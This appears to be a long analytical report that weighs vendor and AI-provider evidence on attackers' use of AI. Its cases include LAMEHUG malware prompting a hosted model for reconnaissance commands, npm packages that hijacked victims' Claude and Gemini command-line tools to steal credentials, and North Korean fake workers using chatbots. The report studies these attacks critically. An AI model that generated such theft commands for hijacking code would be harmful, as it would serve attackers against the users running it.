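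The attackers built the fake login page with Softr, a recognisable commercial platform. If they had generated the same page with a chatbot and hosted it elsewhere, investigators probably couldn't have told that AI was involved. Talos has moderate confidence that criminals have used Softr for similar purposes since at least May 2023, almost three years before the first documented case.

By August 2026, Cisco Talos had better evidence. Its *Why metaphor may dictate your security strategy* (2026) announces a discussion with Talos researcher Arnaud Zobec about attackers who leave behind their AI prompt logs and agent configurations, the same kind of material that exposed STAC6994.

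## CrowdStrike and Unit 42: counts of AI-enabled attacks and faster intrusions

Two reports from February 2026 give figures on AI-enabled attacks and faster intrusions, but neither figure isolates the effect of AI. According to CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026), attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" rose 89% in 2025. This figure counts attacks by certain groups, whether or not they used AI each time. In Unit 42's *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026), the fastest quarter of intrusions reached data theft in 72 minutes, down from 285 a year earlier. Unit 42 links the change to AI, but the figure measures only speed.

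### What the 89% counts

CrowdStrike sells software that monitors customers' computers for attacks, and its analysts track 281 named groups of attackers. The second word of each name gives the group's type or home country, such as SPIDER for criminals, BEAR for Russia and CHOLLIMA for North Korea.

CrowdStrike doesn't explain in the report how a group qualifies as AI-enabled for the 89% figure. A group might qualify by using a chatbot to translate a single lure, or it might have to use AI routinely. CrowdStrike also doesn't say how many groups qualify or how many attacks they carried out in either year. It uses "AI" broadly, too. One of its examples is SparkCat, phone malware that chooses which pictures to steal using optical character recognition, which doesn't require a generative model.

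The wording suggests that once a group qualifies, all its attacks count. A chart in the report, titled "AI threats across the kill chain", supports this reading. It compares the number of incidents in 2024 and 2025 for four groups, including the ransomware group PUNK SPIDER, and one of the increases it shows is 134%. In a separate chapter on ransomware, CrowdStrike reports the same increase for all the PUNK SPIDER intrusions it observed, which reached 198 in 2025. The chart therefore seems to show the groups' total activity, despite its title.

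A small example shows why this matters. Suppose two AI-enabled groups carried out 100 attacks between them in 2024 and 189 in 2025. Their attacks rose 89%, but the number of attacks in which they used AI could have changed by almost any amount:

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All attacks by the two groups | 100 | 189 | up 89% |
| Attacks using AI, if the groups use it occasionally | 20 | 20 | none |
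| Attacks using AI, if the groups adopt it widely in 2025 | 5 | 150 | up 2,900% |

If the groups use AI only occasionally, they may have grown by recruiting more people. The 89% figure is much too low as a measure of AI's spread if they adopted it widely. CrowdStrike also doesn't count attacks by groups it doesn't know use AI, even if a model carried out most of the attack.

If CrowdStrike added groups during 2025 as it discovered their use of AI, the total could also have risen for that reason alone. CrowdStrike says most of the groups that took up AI attacked more than in 2024, which suggests it compared the same groups in both years, but it doesn't confirm this.

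Even a fixed list would probably favour groups that were growing. Suppose investigators have a 2% chance of noticing AI use in any one intrusion. They would then have about a one in three chance of noticing it at least once if a group carried out 20 intrusions, and an 87% chance if it carried out 100. A group that had a busy 2025 is therefore more likely to be labelled AI-enabled, whether or not AI made it busier.

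CrowdStrike doesn't publish a comparison between these groups and groups not known to use AI. If attacks by the other groups rose by 10%, AI would be a much better explanation for the 89% increase than if they rose by 80%. CrowdStrike's count of observed attacks may also rise when it gains customers.

### How the attackers in CrowdStrike's report used AI

The individual examples are more informative than the percentage. PUNK SPIDER used scripts generated by Google's Gemini to extract passwords from the databases of the backup product Veeam. It probably also used scripts from the Chinese model DeepSeek to shut down database services and destroy forensic evidence. These scripts ran during the attacks, so they could have saved the group time inside the victim's network. CrowdStrike doesn't say how many of the 198 intrusions it found them in.

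The ransomware programs FunkLocker and RALord had the same encryption flaws, which CrowdStrike traced to templates generated by WormGPT, a model without the usual safeguards. Distinctive flaws like these are better evidence of AI use than neat, well-commented code, which people also write.

Other attackers used AI to deceive people. RENAISSANCE SPIDER used it to translate its ClickFix lures into Ukrainian. These lures trick people into running a malicious command on their own computers. Chinese intelligence services used AI to make fake consulting firms look credible when they approached former US government employees on recruitment sites. FAMOUS CHOLLIMA, a North Korean group whose members take remote jobs under false identities, used AI to create the identities and do the jobs.

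CrowdStrike's most detailed case is LAMEHUG, malware that the Russian group FANCY BEAR used against Ukrainian government bodies in mid-2025. It sent built-in prompts to the model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct through the hosting platform Hugging Face. It used one prompt to get commands for collecting details of the computer and its network and saving them in a text file, and another to get commands for copying documents from the user's folders. LAMEHUG then sent what it had collected to the attackers.

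CrowdStrike found that LAMEHUG was not meaningfully more effective or sophisticated than ordinary malware. The attackers had set the model to answer as predictably as possible, so they could have put much the same commands in the program themselves. Getting the commands from a model may still have helped LAMEHUG evade detection, as with PROMPTFLUX. CrowdStrike thinks the group was experimenting.

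These are all AI-assisted attacks. CrowdStrike also mentions evidence that some attackers ran operations through Claude Code with little human oversight, but says attackers had evidently not adopted this method at scale. It concludes that AI mainly improves established techniques. Less skilled attackers often make mistakes with AI because they can't tell when the model's output is wrong.

### One attack and 90 organisations

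CrowdStrike also found that attackers abused victims' own AI tools at more than 90 organisations, all through one supply-chain attack. In August 2025, an unidentified attacker uploaded malicious packages for Nx, a system for building software, to the npm package manager. The code tried to use AI command-line tools already on the victim's computer, such as Claude and Gemini, to generate commands for stealing login credentials and cryptocurrency. CrowdStrike responded to more than 90 customers whose systems were running the code.

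The number measures how far one set of packages spread and gives little evidence of how many attackers use this method. It may also overstate how many organisations had the AI part work, because some of the affected computers may not have had an AI tool installed, and a model may have refused the request.

The method closely matches that of QUIETVAULT, the malware that Mandiant found in an NPM compromise. The two firms may well be describing the same attack, so adding up the examples in their reports could count it twice.

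CrowdStrike also left credentials for a cloud account in a public GitHub repository as bait. Someone used them to explore the account and then tried to run a Claude model in seven of the provider's regions. Mandiant's report had no example of this kind of misuse.

### What Unit 42 saw and what it inferred

Unit 42's sample is closer to Mandiant's and Sophos's. It covers more than 750 response cases from 1 October 2024 to 30 September 2025, at organisations ranging from fewer than 50 staff to more than 100,000. About 65% of the organisations had their headquarters in the United States. Unit 42 says attackers moved from experimenting with AI to using it routinely in 2025, but it doesn't report how many of its cases involved AI. It acknowledges that its investigators can't directly observe much of this activity.

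In the best-documented case, an insider used their employer's AI assistant to prepare an attack. Forensic analysis showed that the insider asked the assistant about internal systems, had it write a script to knock a service offline and used it to fix errors. Investigators could establish this because the assistant belonged to the victim.

In a second case, an attacker stole sensitive data but had no plan for extorting the victim. He had a model write one, with deadlines and pressure tactics. Visibly drunk, he recorded a threatening video from his bed, reading the script word for word from a screen. Unit 42 states as fact that a model wrote the script but doesn't explain how it knows.

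Unit 42 is more cautious about two other cases. In a ransomware investigation, it recovered scripts for spreading the attackers' program and disabling security software across hundreds of systems. The scripts had unusually thorough comments, several variants built from one template, and fallback steps. Unit 42 calls these features consistent with AI-assisted development. In an extortion case, its negotiators noticed that the criminals' replies hardly varied in tone, grammar or response time. Unit 42 says the criminals could have been using AI or just templates.

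Unit 42 also judged that attackers had used a model to write malicious scripts for Shai-Hulud, a campaign that spread through software packages. It says AI is helping phishing emails succeed more often, but gives no figures comparing success rates with and without AI. Phishing accounted for 22% of initial access in its cases, the same share as software vulnerabilities. Unit 42 calls the evidence of large-scale AI adoption by state-backed groups "limited".

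The report also draws on Unit 42's own tests, including a simulated AI-assisted attack that stole data within 25 minutes. The test shows that a fast attack with AI is possible, but it doesn't show that criminals were carrying out such attacks in 2025.

### The inference from speed to AI

Unit 42 presents its 72 minutes as real-world evidence of the acceleration it produced in the simulation. CrowdStrike makes a similar argument from breakout time, which for criminal groups averaged 29 minutes in 2025, down from 48 in 2024. Both arguments depend on four premises:

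1. Intrusions got much faster between 2024 and 2025.
2. Attackers themselves sped up, and the firms weren't just seeing more of the kinds of case that are always fast.
3. Attackers used AI in the part of the intrusion that the firms timed.
4. AI saved the time, rather than something else that changed over the same period.

The best-supported premise is that intrusions got faster. The average breakout time reported by CrowdStrike has fallen every year since 2021, from 98 minutes to 84, 62, 48 and then 29. Sophos, which has a different set of customers, found that attackers targeted Active Directory 70% sooner than the year before.

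The size of the change is less certain. About a quarter of Unit 42's 2025 cases reached data theft within 72 minutes, compared with 285 minutes for the same share in 2024. But the share that took under an hour rose only from 19% to 22%. Reaching a quarter of cases therefore required another 6 percentage points beyond the first hour in 2024 and another 3 in 2025. Relatively few cases fall just beyond the first hour, so a small increase in very fast intrusions can change the time for the fastest quarter by hours.

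About three more cases in every 100 therefore took less than an hour in 2025 than in 2024, which is a real increase but sounds much smaller than "four times faster". The median across all cases was two days. Unit 42 says its speed figures compare calendar years, but its cases end in September 2025, so the 2025 figure may cover only nine months.

CrowdStrike's average has a different weakness: a few slow cases can raise it a lot. If 95 of 100 intrusions break out in 20 minutes and the other five take 580, the average is 48 minutes. If only two take 580 minutes the next year and the rest still take 20, the average drops to about 31, even though the typical attacker is no faster. CrowdStrike doesn't publish a median for comparison. Still, a change in the number of slow cases is unlikely to explain four consecutive annual falls.

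A changed mix of cases, rather than faster attackers, could explain part of Unit 42's result. Data from online business applications was relevant to 23% of its cases, up from 18% in 2024. An attacker who steals a valid token for a customer database can often start downloading immediately, without first moving through the company's network. If many of the extra cases were fast, they could account for the whole three-point rise in thefts within an hour. Unit 42 doesn't publish speeds by type of case, so readers can't check this. It also says it worked increasingly with larger organisations and emphasised cases that reveal emerging trends.

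Access prepared in advance can have a similar effect. If a criminal group buys a login from someone who has already explored the network, it can move through the network as soon as it signs in. Whether the measured time includes the earlier exploration depends on whether traces of it survive. The 22-second hand-offs Mandiant reported show how quickly one group can take over from another without AI.

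**AI can shorten breakout time or time to data theft only if attackers use it during the period measured.** Both periods start when the attacker gets in, but much of the AI use in the two reports comes earlier. If the group attacking the imaginary pump manufacturer asks a model to write its invoice email, it may save an hour of work. That hour doesn't affect breakout time, because CrowdStrike starts measuring when the group signs in with the clerk's password. Using AI in ransom negotiations usually doesn't shorten the time to data theft either, because the data has usually been stolen by then.

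Some uses of AI, such as PUNK SPIDER's password scripts, do fall within the timed part of an intrusion. A model could also help an intruder choose commands there. An agent could do more, but CrowdStrike found no large-scale use of agents. AI scripts and advice could explain the drop in average times only if they played a part in many intrusions, and neither firm shows that they did.

The longer trend makes it harder to argue that AI made breakout times shorter. Breakout time was already falling between 2021 and 2022, and ChatGPT came out only at the end of November 2022, so AI can't explain much of that first drop. The 40% drop in 2025 was the steepest of the four, so AI may have added to an existing trend, but whatever caused the earlier drops may also have continued.

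Stolen credentials are one possible reason intrusions got faster. An intruder with a valid account doesn't need to defeat each security control along the way, and Unit 42 found that techniques aimed at identities, such as phishing and password theft, accounted for 65% of initial access. This helps explain why intrusions can be fast, but it explains the speedup less well, because previously stolen credentials fell to 13% of initial access in Unit 42's 2025 data, and password guessing fell from 13% to 8%. Phone calls to help desks fit the timing better, because Unit 42 thinks they drove much of the long rise in its "other social engineering" category, from 3% in 2021 to 11% in 2025.

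Ordinary automation could also explain the faster intrusions. CrowdStrike's fastest recorded breakout took 27 seconds. Adam Meyers estimates that a person enters at most 40 commands an hour, or one every 90 seconds, so some kind of program almost certainly carried out the breakout. At the pace he gave for the ARTEX agent, a model could have issued about 11 commands in that time. A prepared script could have issued many more, and attackers were using scripts long before language models existed.

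The report's example of a fast theft involves no AI. A member of the criminal group CHATTY SPIDER phoned an employee of a US law firm and persuaded them to share control of their computer through Quick Assist, Microsoft's remote-help program. The attacker downloaded WinSCP, an ordinary file-transfer tool, within two and a half minutes. A firewall blocked WinSCP, so the attacker opened Google Drive ten seconds later and began copying files there just after four minutes. CrowdStrike detected the theft before it was complete.

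The firms could use their own data to test more directly whether AI speeds up intrusions. CrowdStrike could compare the speed of PUNK SPIDER's intrusions with and without AI-generated scripts, and Unit 42 could check whether signs of AI were more common in its fastest cases than in its slowest. Neither has published such a comparison. Their published findings support the claim that intrusions are generally getting faster, with AI as one possible contributor among several.

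### The press releases and the reports

CrowdStrike's (2026) press release shortened an 89% increase in attacks by AI-enabled adversaries to "AI-enabled attacks surge 89%", which changes what the number measures. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly in the Last Year, Warns CrowdStrike* went further, reporting that the number of AI-enabled attacks had nearly doubled.

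The press release also says breakout time fell "as AI accelerated attacks", and gives the four-minute theft in the same paragraph. In the report, the page on breakout time doesn't mention AI, and the theft is the one involving the phone call to the law firm. The press release cites LAMEHUG as a sign that state-backed attackers are using AI more, but omits CrowdStrike's finding that the malware was no more effective than usual. It also misreports a figure unrelated to AI. The report describes a 42% increase in vulnerabilities that attackers exploited before public disclosure, but the press release says attackers exploited 42% of all vulnerabilities before disclosure.

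Unit 42's parent company made similar changes in its press release. Palo Alto Networks' *Adversaries leverage AI to accelerate attacks, exploiting identity weakness and enterprise complexity* (2026) lists AI among the things that "fuel the majority of breaches". The report's figures could support this for identity weaknesses, which mattered in almost 90% of investigations, but it has no such figures for AI. It describes attackers as still early in adopting AI. The press release also quotes Sam Rubin, who leads Unit 42, saying that attackers use autonomous AI agents, but none of the AI cases in the report involves an agent breaking in on its own.

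Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026), a blog post about the report, attributes the 72-minute figure to "the fastest cases" under a heading that says AI is compressing the attack timeline. BusinessWorld's *AI-driven cyberattacks now breach systems in 72 minutes, study finds* omits that qualification and presents 72 minutes as the time attackers in general need, with AI as the cause.

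Both companies sell AI-based defences, and customers worried about attacks at machine speed have a reason to buy them. CrowdStrike recommends adding specialised AI agents to security teams, and Unit 42 calls for agents that investigate and contain attacks automatically. This commercial interest doesn't make their measurements wrong, but it helps explain why the headlines feature AI when the reports' strongest evidence concerns logins, permissions and missing controls. Unit 42 found that preventable gaps materially helped the attackers in more than 90% of incidents.

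Some time after the report came out, Andy Piazza, Unit 42's senior director of threat intelligence, gave a more restrained view in Unit 42's *AI, Automation and Attacks*. He said demand for stories about AI's impact was feeding hype that made these attacks look more common than they were. He added that Unit 42 had not seen a meaningful shift in capabilities and that campaigns using AI had not yet had major impacts.

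### The firms' best case

The firms can argue more strongly that AI saves attackers work. Unit 42 says ransomware groups need less operator time when a model writes scripts and drafts messages to victims. The same people can then attack more companies, even if no single attack goes faster. On this view, the number of attacks is a better measure of AI's effect than breakout time, and PUNK SPIDER's growth from about 85 intrusions to 198 is what one would expect. CrowdStrike thinks moderately resourced groups like this one benefit most.

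Meyers's statement in the CrowdStrike press release that AI was shortening the time "between intent and execution" also fits this argument. That time includes the days a group might spend choosing targets, writing lures and preparing tools, which breakout time doesn't measure. Work done beforehand can also speed up the intrusion itself, since a script that took an afternoon to prepare with a model may finish in seconds on the victim's network.

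The firms are also right that finding few traces of AI doesn't show that attackers rarely use it. AI may therefore have contributed to both the growth in attacks and their speed, but the available figures don't show how much.

Later evidence is more direct. Richard Emerson, a senior manager at Unit 42, described in a company interview ransomware in which an AI agent handled several stages of an extortion operation, though not fully autonomously. In August 2026, CrowdStrike (2026) reported that detection leads triggered by AI agents had grown 2.5 times as fast as those triggered by people. A lead is only a reason to investigate, and a company's own AI agents might trigger one, so this isn't a count of attacks either. Both firms described agent-run intrusions that autumn, and these are better evidence because they involve commands and files the attackers left behind.

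## Fake job applicants and deepfake calls: operations seen from both sides

Unlike most intrusions, job fraud by North Korean IT workers can leave good evidence with both the victim and the AI provider. The employer has the worker's CV, the interviewers' memories and months of activity on a company laptop. If the worker used a commercial model for help, the provider has its own record of the same job, so the two accounts can be compared directly.

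### How the scheme works

North Korea places IT workers in remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities, and their wages help pay for its nuclear weapons and missiles. The Korea Times' *Suspected N. Korean IT worker found at S. Korean firm* (2026) reports that eleven countries issued a joint alert about the scheme in July 2026. That month, an FBI official disclosed that one such worker had been doing contract work inside a US federal agency, according to Critical Start's *The Threat of North Korean IT Workers*.

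Suppose the imaginary pump manufacturer advertises for a remote web developer. A North Korean worker applies, posing as an American under an invented name or a stolen identity. A model can write his work history and tailor his CV to the advertisement, and an image generator can create his profile photo. At the video interview, he can read a model's answers off the screen or use software that alters his face.

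The manufacturer then mails a laptop to the new employee's American address. Someone there plugs it in and leaves it running, and the worker controls it from abroad, so the connection seems to come from an American home. A place that houses these laptops is called a laptop farm. In October 2026, US authorities announced that they had searched more than 40 suspected farms in Texas and seized about 187 laptops and other devices, in a scheme that involved more than 70 American companies.

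After that the worker does the job, perhaps using a model to write code and messages to colleagues. The joint alert warns that some workers also steal data and cryptocurrency. ITPro's *Fake IT worker schemes are ramping up* reports that KnowBe4, a security-training company, caught its fake employee trying to load malware onto a company device. AI can help with most of these steps, but the scheme still needs people to receive the laptops and lend their identities.

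In a related North Korean scheme, a group called WaterPlum, or Contagious Interview, poses as recruiters and gets developers to run a malicious file, often as a coding test. The group infected at least 30,000 computers between about December 2025 and July 2026, according to VOA's *How North Korea turns job interviews into cyber traps*. The FBI and Japanese police believe that its members and some of the fake applicants work for the same bureau of the ruling party. The two groups shared some internet addresses, and identity documents stolen from real developers could help the fake applicants.

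### What employers and responders found

Kutscher attributes 6% of Mandiant's 2025 cases with a known initial vector to insiders, the same share as email phishing and up from 5% in 2024. That is at most about 25 cases, given an estimated 412 in all. Most of these insiders were North Korean IT workers, and criminals had bribed some of the others for their company credentials.

The median dwell time in the North Korean cases was 122 days, against 14 for all of Mandiant's investigations. After 122 days, a company that keeps its logs for 90 days would have lost those from the worker's first month. It would probably still have the CV and the emails, but it would have video of the interview only if someone had recorded it. Mandiant doesn't report how many of these workers used AI.

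CrowdStrike's numbers are much larger. Its 2025 Threat Hunting Report counted more than 320 companies that North Korean workers had infiltrated in 12 months, up 220%, according to Fortune (2025). This implies about 100 companies in the previous 12 months. Adam Meyers said CrowdStrike was investigating about one incident a day.

The difference between the two firms is unsurprising because CrowdStrike continuously monitors its customers' computers, while an employer that discovers a fake worker can often close the account without calling in Mandiant. Inconsistent naming also makes counts hard to compare. Recorded Future's *PurpleDelta's Fraudulent Employment Operations* lists CrowdStrike's FAMOUS CHOLLIMA among the names for the fake applicants, but Anthropic lists it for the fake recruiters, so a count of the group's activity could include both schemes.

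CrowdStrike says the workers succeed mostly because they automate the process of getting and keeping a job. In the passages that CoinGeek quotes, it describes workers who use AI to draft CVs, change their appearance in interviews, write code and translate. CrowdStrike described much the same uses in its *Global Threat Report* of February 2026. But the 220% figure is for infiltrated companies and does not measure AI use. Publicity about the scheme may also have led more employers to check their remote staff, which would raise the count even if the number of fake workers stayed the same.

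Later cases suggest that the workers have moved beyond technology jobs. Paganini (2026), in *North Korea-linked IT Workers Are Getting Hired Inside Western Companies*, reports that the security firm Huntress confirmed five North Korea-linked hires in 2026, in IT, sales and marketing, and healthcare. TechRadar's *North Korea expands fraudulent job resumes* lists AI among the ways the workers avoid detection, along with stolen identities, forged documents and proxies. According to Help Net Security's *North Korean remote workers are broadening their job hunt beyond IT*, Huntress points out that the workers are hard to detect because they don't break in and often do the work they were hired for.

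Employers can also mistake an ordinary impostor for a deepfake. IT Brew's *So you hired a deepfake. Now what?* opens with a new hire at Spokeo, a people-search company. The man in the interview had a large moustache, but the man at orientation had none, and Spokeo fired him within hours. Someone else had done the interview, which doesn't require AI.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic saw

OpenAI's case study *Deceptive Employment Scheme* (February 2025) describes dozens of banned accounts whose users sought help at every stage of getting a job. They asked ChatGPT for CVs and cover letters tailored to particular vacancies, invented referees for the applicants, and wrote social-media posts to find people who would host laptops or lend their identities. They also seem to have used the model to answer interview questions.

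After apparently getting jobs, the applicants asked the model to write code and messages to colleagues, and to help with technical problems. They also asked for excuses for avoiding video calls, working odd hours and logging in from unauthorised countries. The requests for excuses are the best evidence of fraud, because many honest developers ask a model to fix their code but few need a cover story for where they are.

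A second case study with the same main title, OpenAI's *Deceptive Employment Scheme* (June 2025), found a division of labour. Core operators tried to automate CV writing by combining job descriptions with templates of skills and invented people. They also researched ways to control company laptops from abroad, hide their location and feed video from another source into a live call. Some accounts asked for code that would move the mouse automatically or keep a computer awake.

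The other users seemed to be contractors. They used ChatGPT to complete applications and to write to the core operators about their pay. There were some signs that people in Africa were posing as applicants, so a fake worker's account doesn't necessarily belong to a North Korean. OpenAI couldn't determine the users' nationalities or locations in either case, or whether the June operations had succeeded.

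Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), from August, breaks down what such workers used Claude for:

| Use of Claude | Share of activity |
|---|---|
| Building the visible parts of websites and apps | 61% |
| General programming and scripting | 26% |
| Preparing for interviews | 10% |
| Programming servers and databases | 3% |

Anthropic judged that about 80% of the use was consistent with someone already having a job. If that is right, the workers used the model mainly to help them keep their jobs. The table has no row for writing CVs or inventing identities, although Anthropic describes both, so it may not cover everything the workers did.

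Anthropic's boldest claim is that these workers apparently couldn't write code, fix faults or communicate professionally without Claude. Its examples include questions about how to check whether the programming language Go was installed and what an emoticon meant. Anthropic labels these prompts as simulated, so they are illustrations rather than quotes from the logs.

A provider's evidence can't fully support this claim. Anthropic sees the code workers ask for but not the code they write alone. Its sample also includes only people who used Claude, so it may be missing the most capable workers. Very basic questions are better evidence of inexperience than requests for code, but some could have come from contractors like those in OpenAI's case. The joint alert of July 2026 still describes the workers as skilled, according to The Korea Times. Both descriptions could be true of different people.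 AI may have let North Korea add less capable workers to an existing skilled workforce, which would also help explain the growth CrowdStrike found.

Anthropic relied on others for information about what happened at the employers. Its full report cites public reporting for the claim that the workers held jobs at Fortune 500 companies, while its announcement, Anthropic (2025), presents this as its own discovery. A request to fix a web page may suggest that the user has a job, but it doesn't show whether the employer was satisfied or ever paid.

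### Comparing the accounts point by point

| Stage | Employers, responders and governments | AI providers |
|---|---|---|
| CV and identity | AI-drafted CVs, stolen identities and forged documents | Requests for CVs, work histories and invented referees |
| Interview answers | AI help during live interviews | Interview practice and answers to live questions |
| Altered video | Faces altered with AI | Research on feeding other video into calls, and excuses for avoiding them |
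| Company laptop | Laptop farms and remote-access tools | Questions about hiding a location or keeping a laptop awake |
| Daily work | Real work, with AI coding and translation tools | Requests for code, fixes and messages to colleagues |
| Result | Confirmed hires and time before detection | Signs of employment, but no independent measure of success |

The two sides agree closely on the CVs, the interview answers and the daily work, but less on altered video. CrowdStrike describes workers who deepfake their appearance, while OpenAI found workers researching video tools and, in February, no use of its own speech-to-speech tools. Both findings can be true, because face-swapping software can run on the worker's own computer without involving ChatGPT or Claude. Some workers may also have stayed off camera, as their excuses suggest.

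Part of the agreement comes from how the providers found the accounts. OpenAI connected its February accounts to North Korea because their behaviour matched what Microsoft and Google had published about the scheme. Anthropic found its first accounts through public reporting and others through private exchanges with other companies. A provider that searches for accounts resembling a known scheme will find users who behave like the known workers. The division between operators and contractors, and the breakdown of Claude's use, are more valuable because an employer could hardly have seen either.

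These provider reports date from 2025, whereas Huntress's cases and the joint alert are from 2026. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) is later, but it describes two groups of accounts that probably originated in China. The comparison is therefore stronger for 2025 than for the newer sales and healthcare jobs.

None of these sources publicly matches a banned account to an employer's investigation. OpenAI came closer in the Chinese phishing case of October 2025, where an email address reportedly linked a ChatGPT account to phishing messages. For a fake worker, the equivalent would be an email address used for both the job application and the user's AI account. A match between a CV an employer received and one a model wrote would also be strong evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic exchange information with other companies, so they may have made such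 matches privately.

Two other North Korean cases have partial links:

- **Fake recruiters.** On 22 October 2024, the Contagious Interview group created four accounts with Anthropic, using internet addresses and domains that Google and the security company Silent Push had already reported. Automated checks banned two of the accounts, and the group abandoned the others. It never sent a prompt, so the accounts show an interest in Claude but no use of it.
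- **Malware developers.** OpenAI banned Korean-language accounts in 2025 after finding technical details that overlapped with research by the security company Trellix. Trellix had connected similar activity to phishing against South Korean diplomatic missions.

Researchers can also watch the workers directly. In *Smile, You’re on Camera. Part 2*, Eldritch and García describe setting up a fake cryptocurrency finance company, hiring suspected members of FAMOUS CHOLLIMA and following their work. Mascellino (2026) reports in *North Korean Hiring Fraud Runs on AI and US Laptop Farms* that the security company Nisos infiltrated a group that relied on AI in interviews and on a US laptop farm. In such operations, investigators can observe the work an employer receives and some of how the worker produces it, without waiting for a provider to publish its logs.

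### The UNC1069 video call

A deepfake call can leave much less evidence. *UNC1069 Targets Cryptocurrency Sector with New Tooling and AI-Enabled Social Engineering* (Inman and Hernandez, 2026) describes Mandiant's investigation of an intrusion at a financial technology company that works with cryptocurrency. Mandiant attributes the intrusion to UNC1069, a profit-seeking group with suspected ties to North Korea. The title calls the social engineering "AI-enabled", but the text refers more cautiously to "reported usage of AI-generated video".

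The attackers contacted the victim on Telegram through the account of a cryptocurrency executive. After building rapport, they sent a link to schedule a 30-minute meeting, which led to a fake Zoom page on their own server. The victim reported that the page showed a video, apparently a deepfake, of another cryptocurrency company's chief executive.

The fake meeting then seemed to have a sound problem, and the attackers gave the victim commands to fix it, a technique called ClickFix. Most of the commands looked like normal audio checks, but one downloaded and ran the attackers' code.

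Mandiant has good forensic evidence for what followed. It recovered the fake meeting page, which had one set of commands for Macs and another for Windows. The victim's Mac had no endpoint detection software, but Apple's built-in protection, XProtect, had recorded suspicious programs, including some that the attackers had since deleted. Investigators used the timestamps in those records to reconstruct the order in which the malware ran. They established that one early script had run but couldn't recover its contents.

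Mandiant found seven families of malware on the machine, six of them new to the firm. One program stole saved passwords, notes, and data from the browser and Telegram. Another installed a browser extension that was disguised as a tool for editing Google Docs offline and could record what the victim typed. Inman and Hernandez conclude that the attackers wanted to steal cryptocurrency and use the victim's identity to deceive other people.

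The evidence for the hijacked Telegram account is weaker. Mandiant found a warning on another social-media profile, apparently posted by the executive, but couldn't contact the executive to confirm it.

**The only evidence of a deepfake in the UNC1069 case is the victim's account.** Mandiant found no forensic evidence to independently confirm that the call used AI. It cites an earlier public report of a similar trick, which makes the account more plausible, but the deepfakes alleged in that report were also unconfirmed. Responders can sometimes confirm a deepfake, as Sophos's one verified case shows. A recording of the UNC1069 call might have made that possible, especially if the chief executive had examined it.

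Evidence from outside the case shows that UNC1069 uses AI. Google's threat researchers had reported that the group used Gemini to develop tools and research targets, and that it had begun to use AI-made lures in real operations. Kaspersky claimed that an overlapping group altered images with OpenAI's GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Cyber threat actors* (2025) describes banned accounts with possible North Korean links whose users researched hacking tools and cryptocurrency targets. None of these reports identifies the model, if any, that produced the video in Mandiant's case.

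The attackers may not have needed a deepfake. Because the call supposedly had a sound fault, they didn't have to imitate the chief executive's voice or hold a conversation. A silent clip from an old interview might have been enough to keep the victim on the call until the commands had run.

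## Verizon and Anthropic: banned accounts set beside breach data

The telecommunications company Verizon publishes a yearly report on data breaches, based mainly on what happened to victims. For the 19 May 2026 edition, its analysts also worked with Anthropic to examine what banned users had asked Claude to do. Anthropic published its own, longer study of these users in June.

### Thousands of incidents in a common format

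Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 31,000 security incidents in 145 countries, including more than 22,000 confirmed breaches. Verizon defines an incident as an event that compromises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information, and a breach as an incident in which an unauthorised party is confirmed to have obtained data. The incidents date from 1 November 2024 to 31 October 2025, the same twelve months as Sophos's cases.

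Verizon gets its data from almost a hundred contributors, including response firms, police forces and cyber insurers. They keep records differently, so Verizon converts everything to VERIS, a shared vocabulary for describing who attacked, what they did and what they affected. It also gathers data in bulk on large extortion and espionage campaigns and on ransomware groups.

Because Verizon has so many contributors, its results depend less on one firm's customers than Mandiant's or Sophos's do, but it often doesn't know the specifics of an incident. Its figures can also shift from year to year as contributors come and go, and Verizon warns that it may have too many examples of very common attacks such as ransomware.

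Verizon's analysts had doubted for a couple of years that AI was changing attacks enough to show up in real incidents. They also wondered whether a victim could notice an attacker's use of AI, so they turned to an AI provider.

### The 31% that began with an exploited vulnerability

In Verizon's data, attackers got in by exploiting a software vulnerability in 31% of breaches, up from 20% a year earlier. The figure leaves out breaches that came from mistakes or from insiders misusing their access. Exploitation became the most common way in, ahead of phishing at 16% and credential abuse at 13%. Mandiant's figure for exploits is almost the same, at 32%. Verizon's 31% includes breaches that began with an exploit whether or not the attackers used AI.

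Several news outlets mistakenly reported the 31% figure as being about AI. CGTN's *AI-related data breaches surpass stolen credentials in cyber incidents, report says* (2026), which credits Reuters, opens with the claim that "AI-detected vulnerabilities" had overtaken stolen credentials. Hackread's *Verizon DBIR* includes "AI Helped Hackers Exploit Vulnerabilities in 31% of Recent Breaches" in its headline. ThaiCERT, a national cybersecurity body, made the same mistake in *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026), which also gives 31% in its headline.

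The confusion probably began with Verizon's press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026). It states that 31% of breaches "start with vulnerability exploitation in an AI world", and then that attackers are using AI to exploit known flaws within hours instead of months. A hurried reader could easily take these as one finding, but the press release doesn't give the number of breaches in which attackers used AI this way.

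Verizon's data on patching offer a more ordinary explanation for the rise. Its analysts looked at vulnerabilities on a US government list of those that attackers are known to exploit:

- The median organisation had 16 of them to fix in 2025, up from 11 in 2024.
- Organisations completely fixed 26% of them, down from 38%.
- The median time for a complete fix rose from 32 days to 43.

Most of the flaws that attackers exploited almost every day were also old, with 80% listed in the public register of vulnerabilities before 2024. As in Sophos's cases, attackers did not need a model to find these flaws, though one could help write the exploit code.

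Attackers may have used AI in some of the 31%, and they may also have used it in breaches that began with a phishing email. The figure is therefore neither a minimum nor a maximum for breaches involving AI.

### What 793 banned users wanted

Anthropic's analysis for Verizon covers 793 users whom it banned between March 2025 and February 2026 and whose activity it could study in enough detail. Anthropic sorted their activity by ATT&CK technique. The median user sought help with 15 techniques, and a few with 40 or 50. (Verizon's web page for the report misprints the median as "15%".) Anthropic rated fewer than 1% of the users, at most seven, as high or critical risk.

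Verizon first compared how users wanted to break in with how breaches began. Phishing made up 44% of the AI-assisted techniques for getting in, and exploiting vulnerabilities made up 32%. The 32% is close to the 31% of breaches that began with a vulnerability, but this may be coincidence, because nothing links the requests to the breaches.

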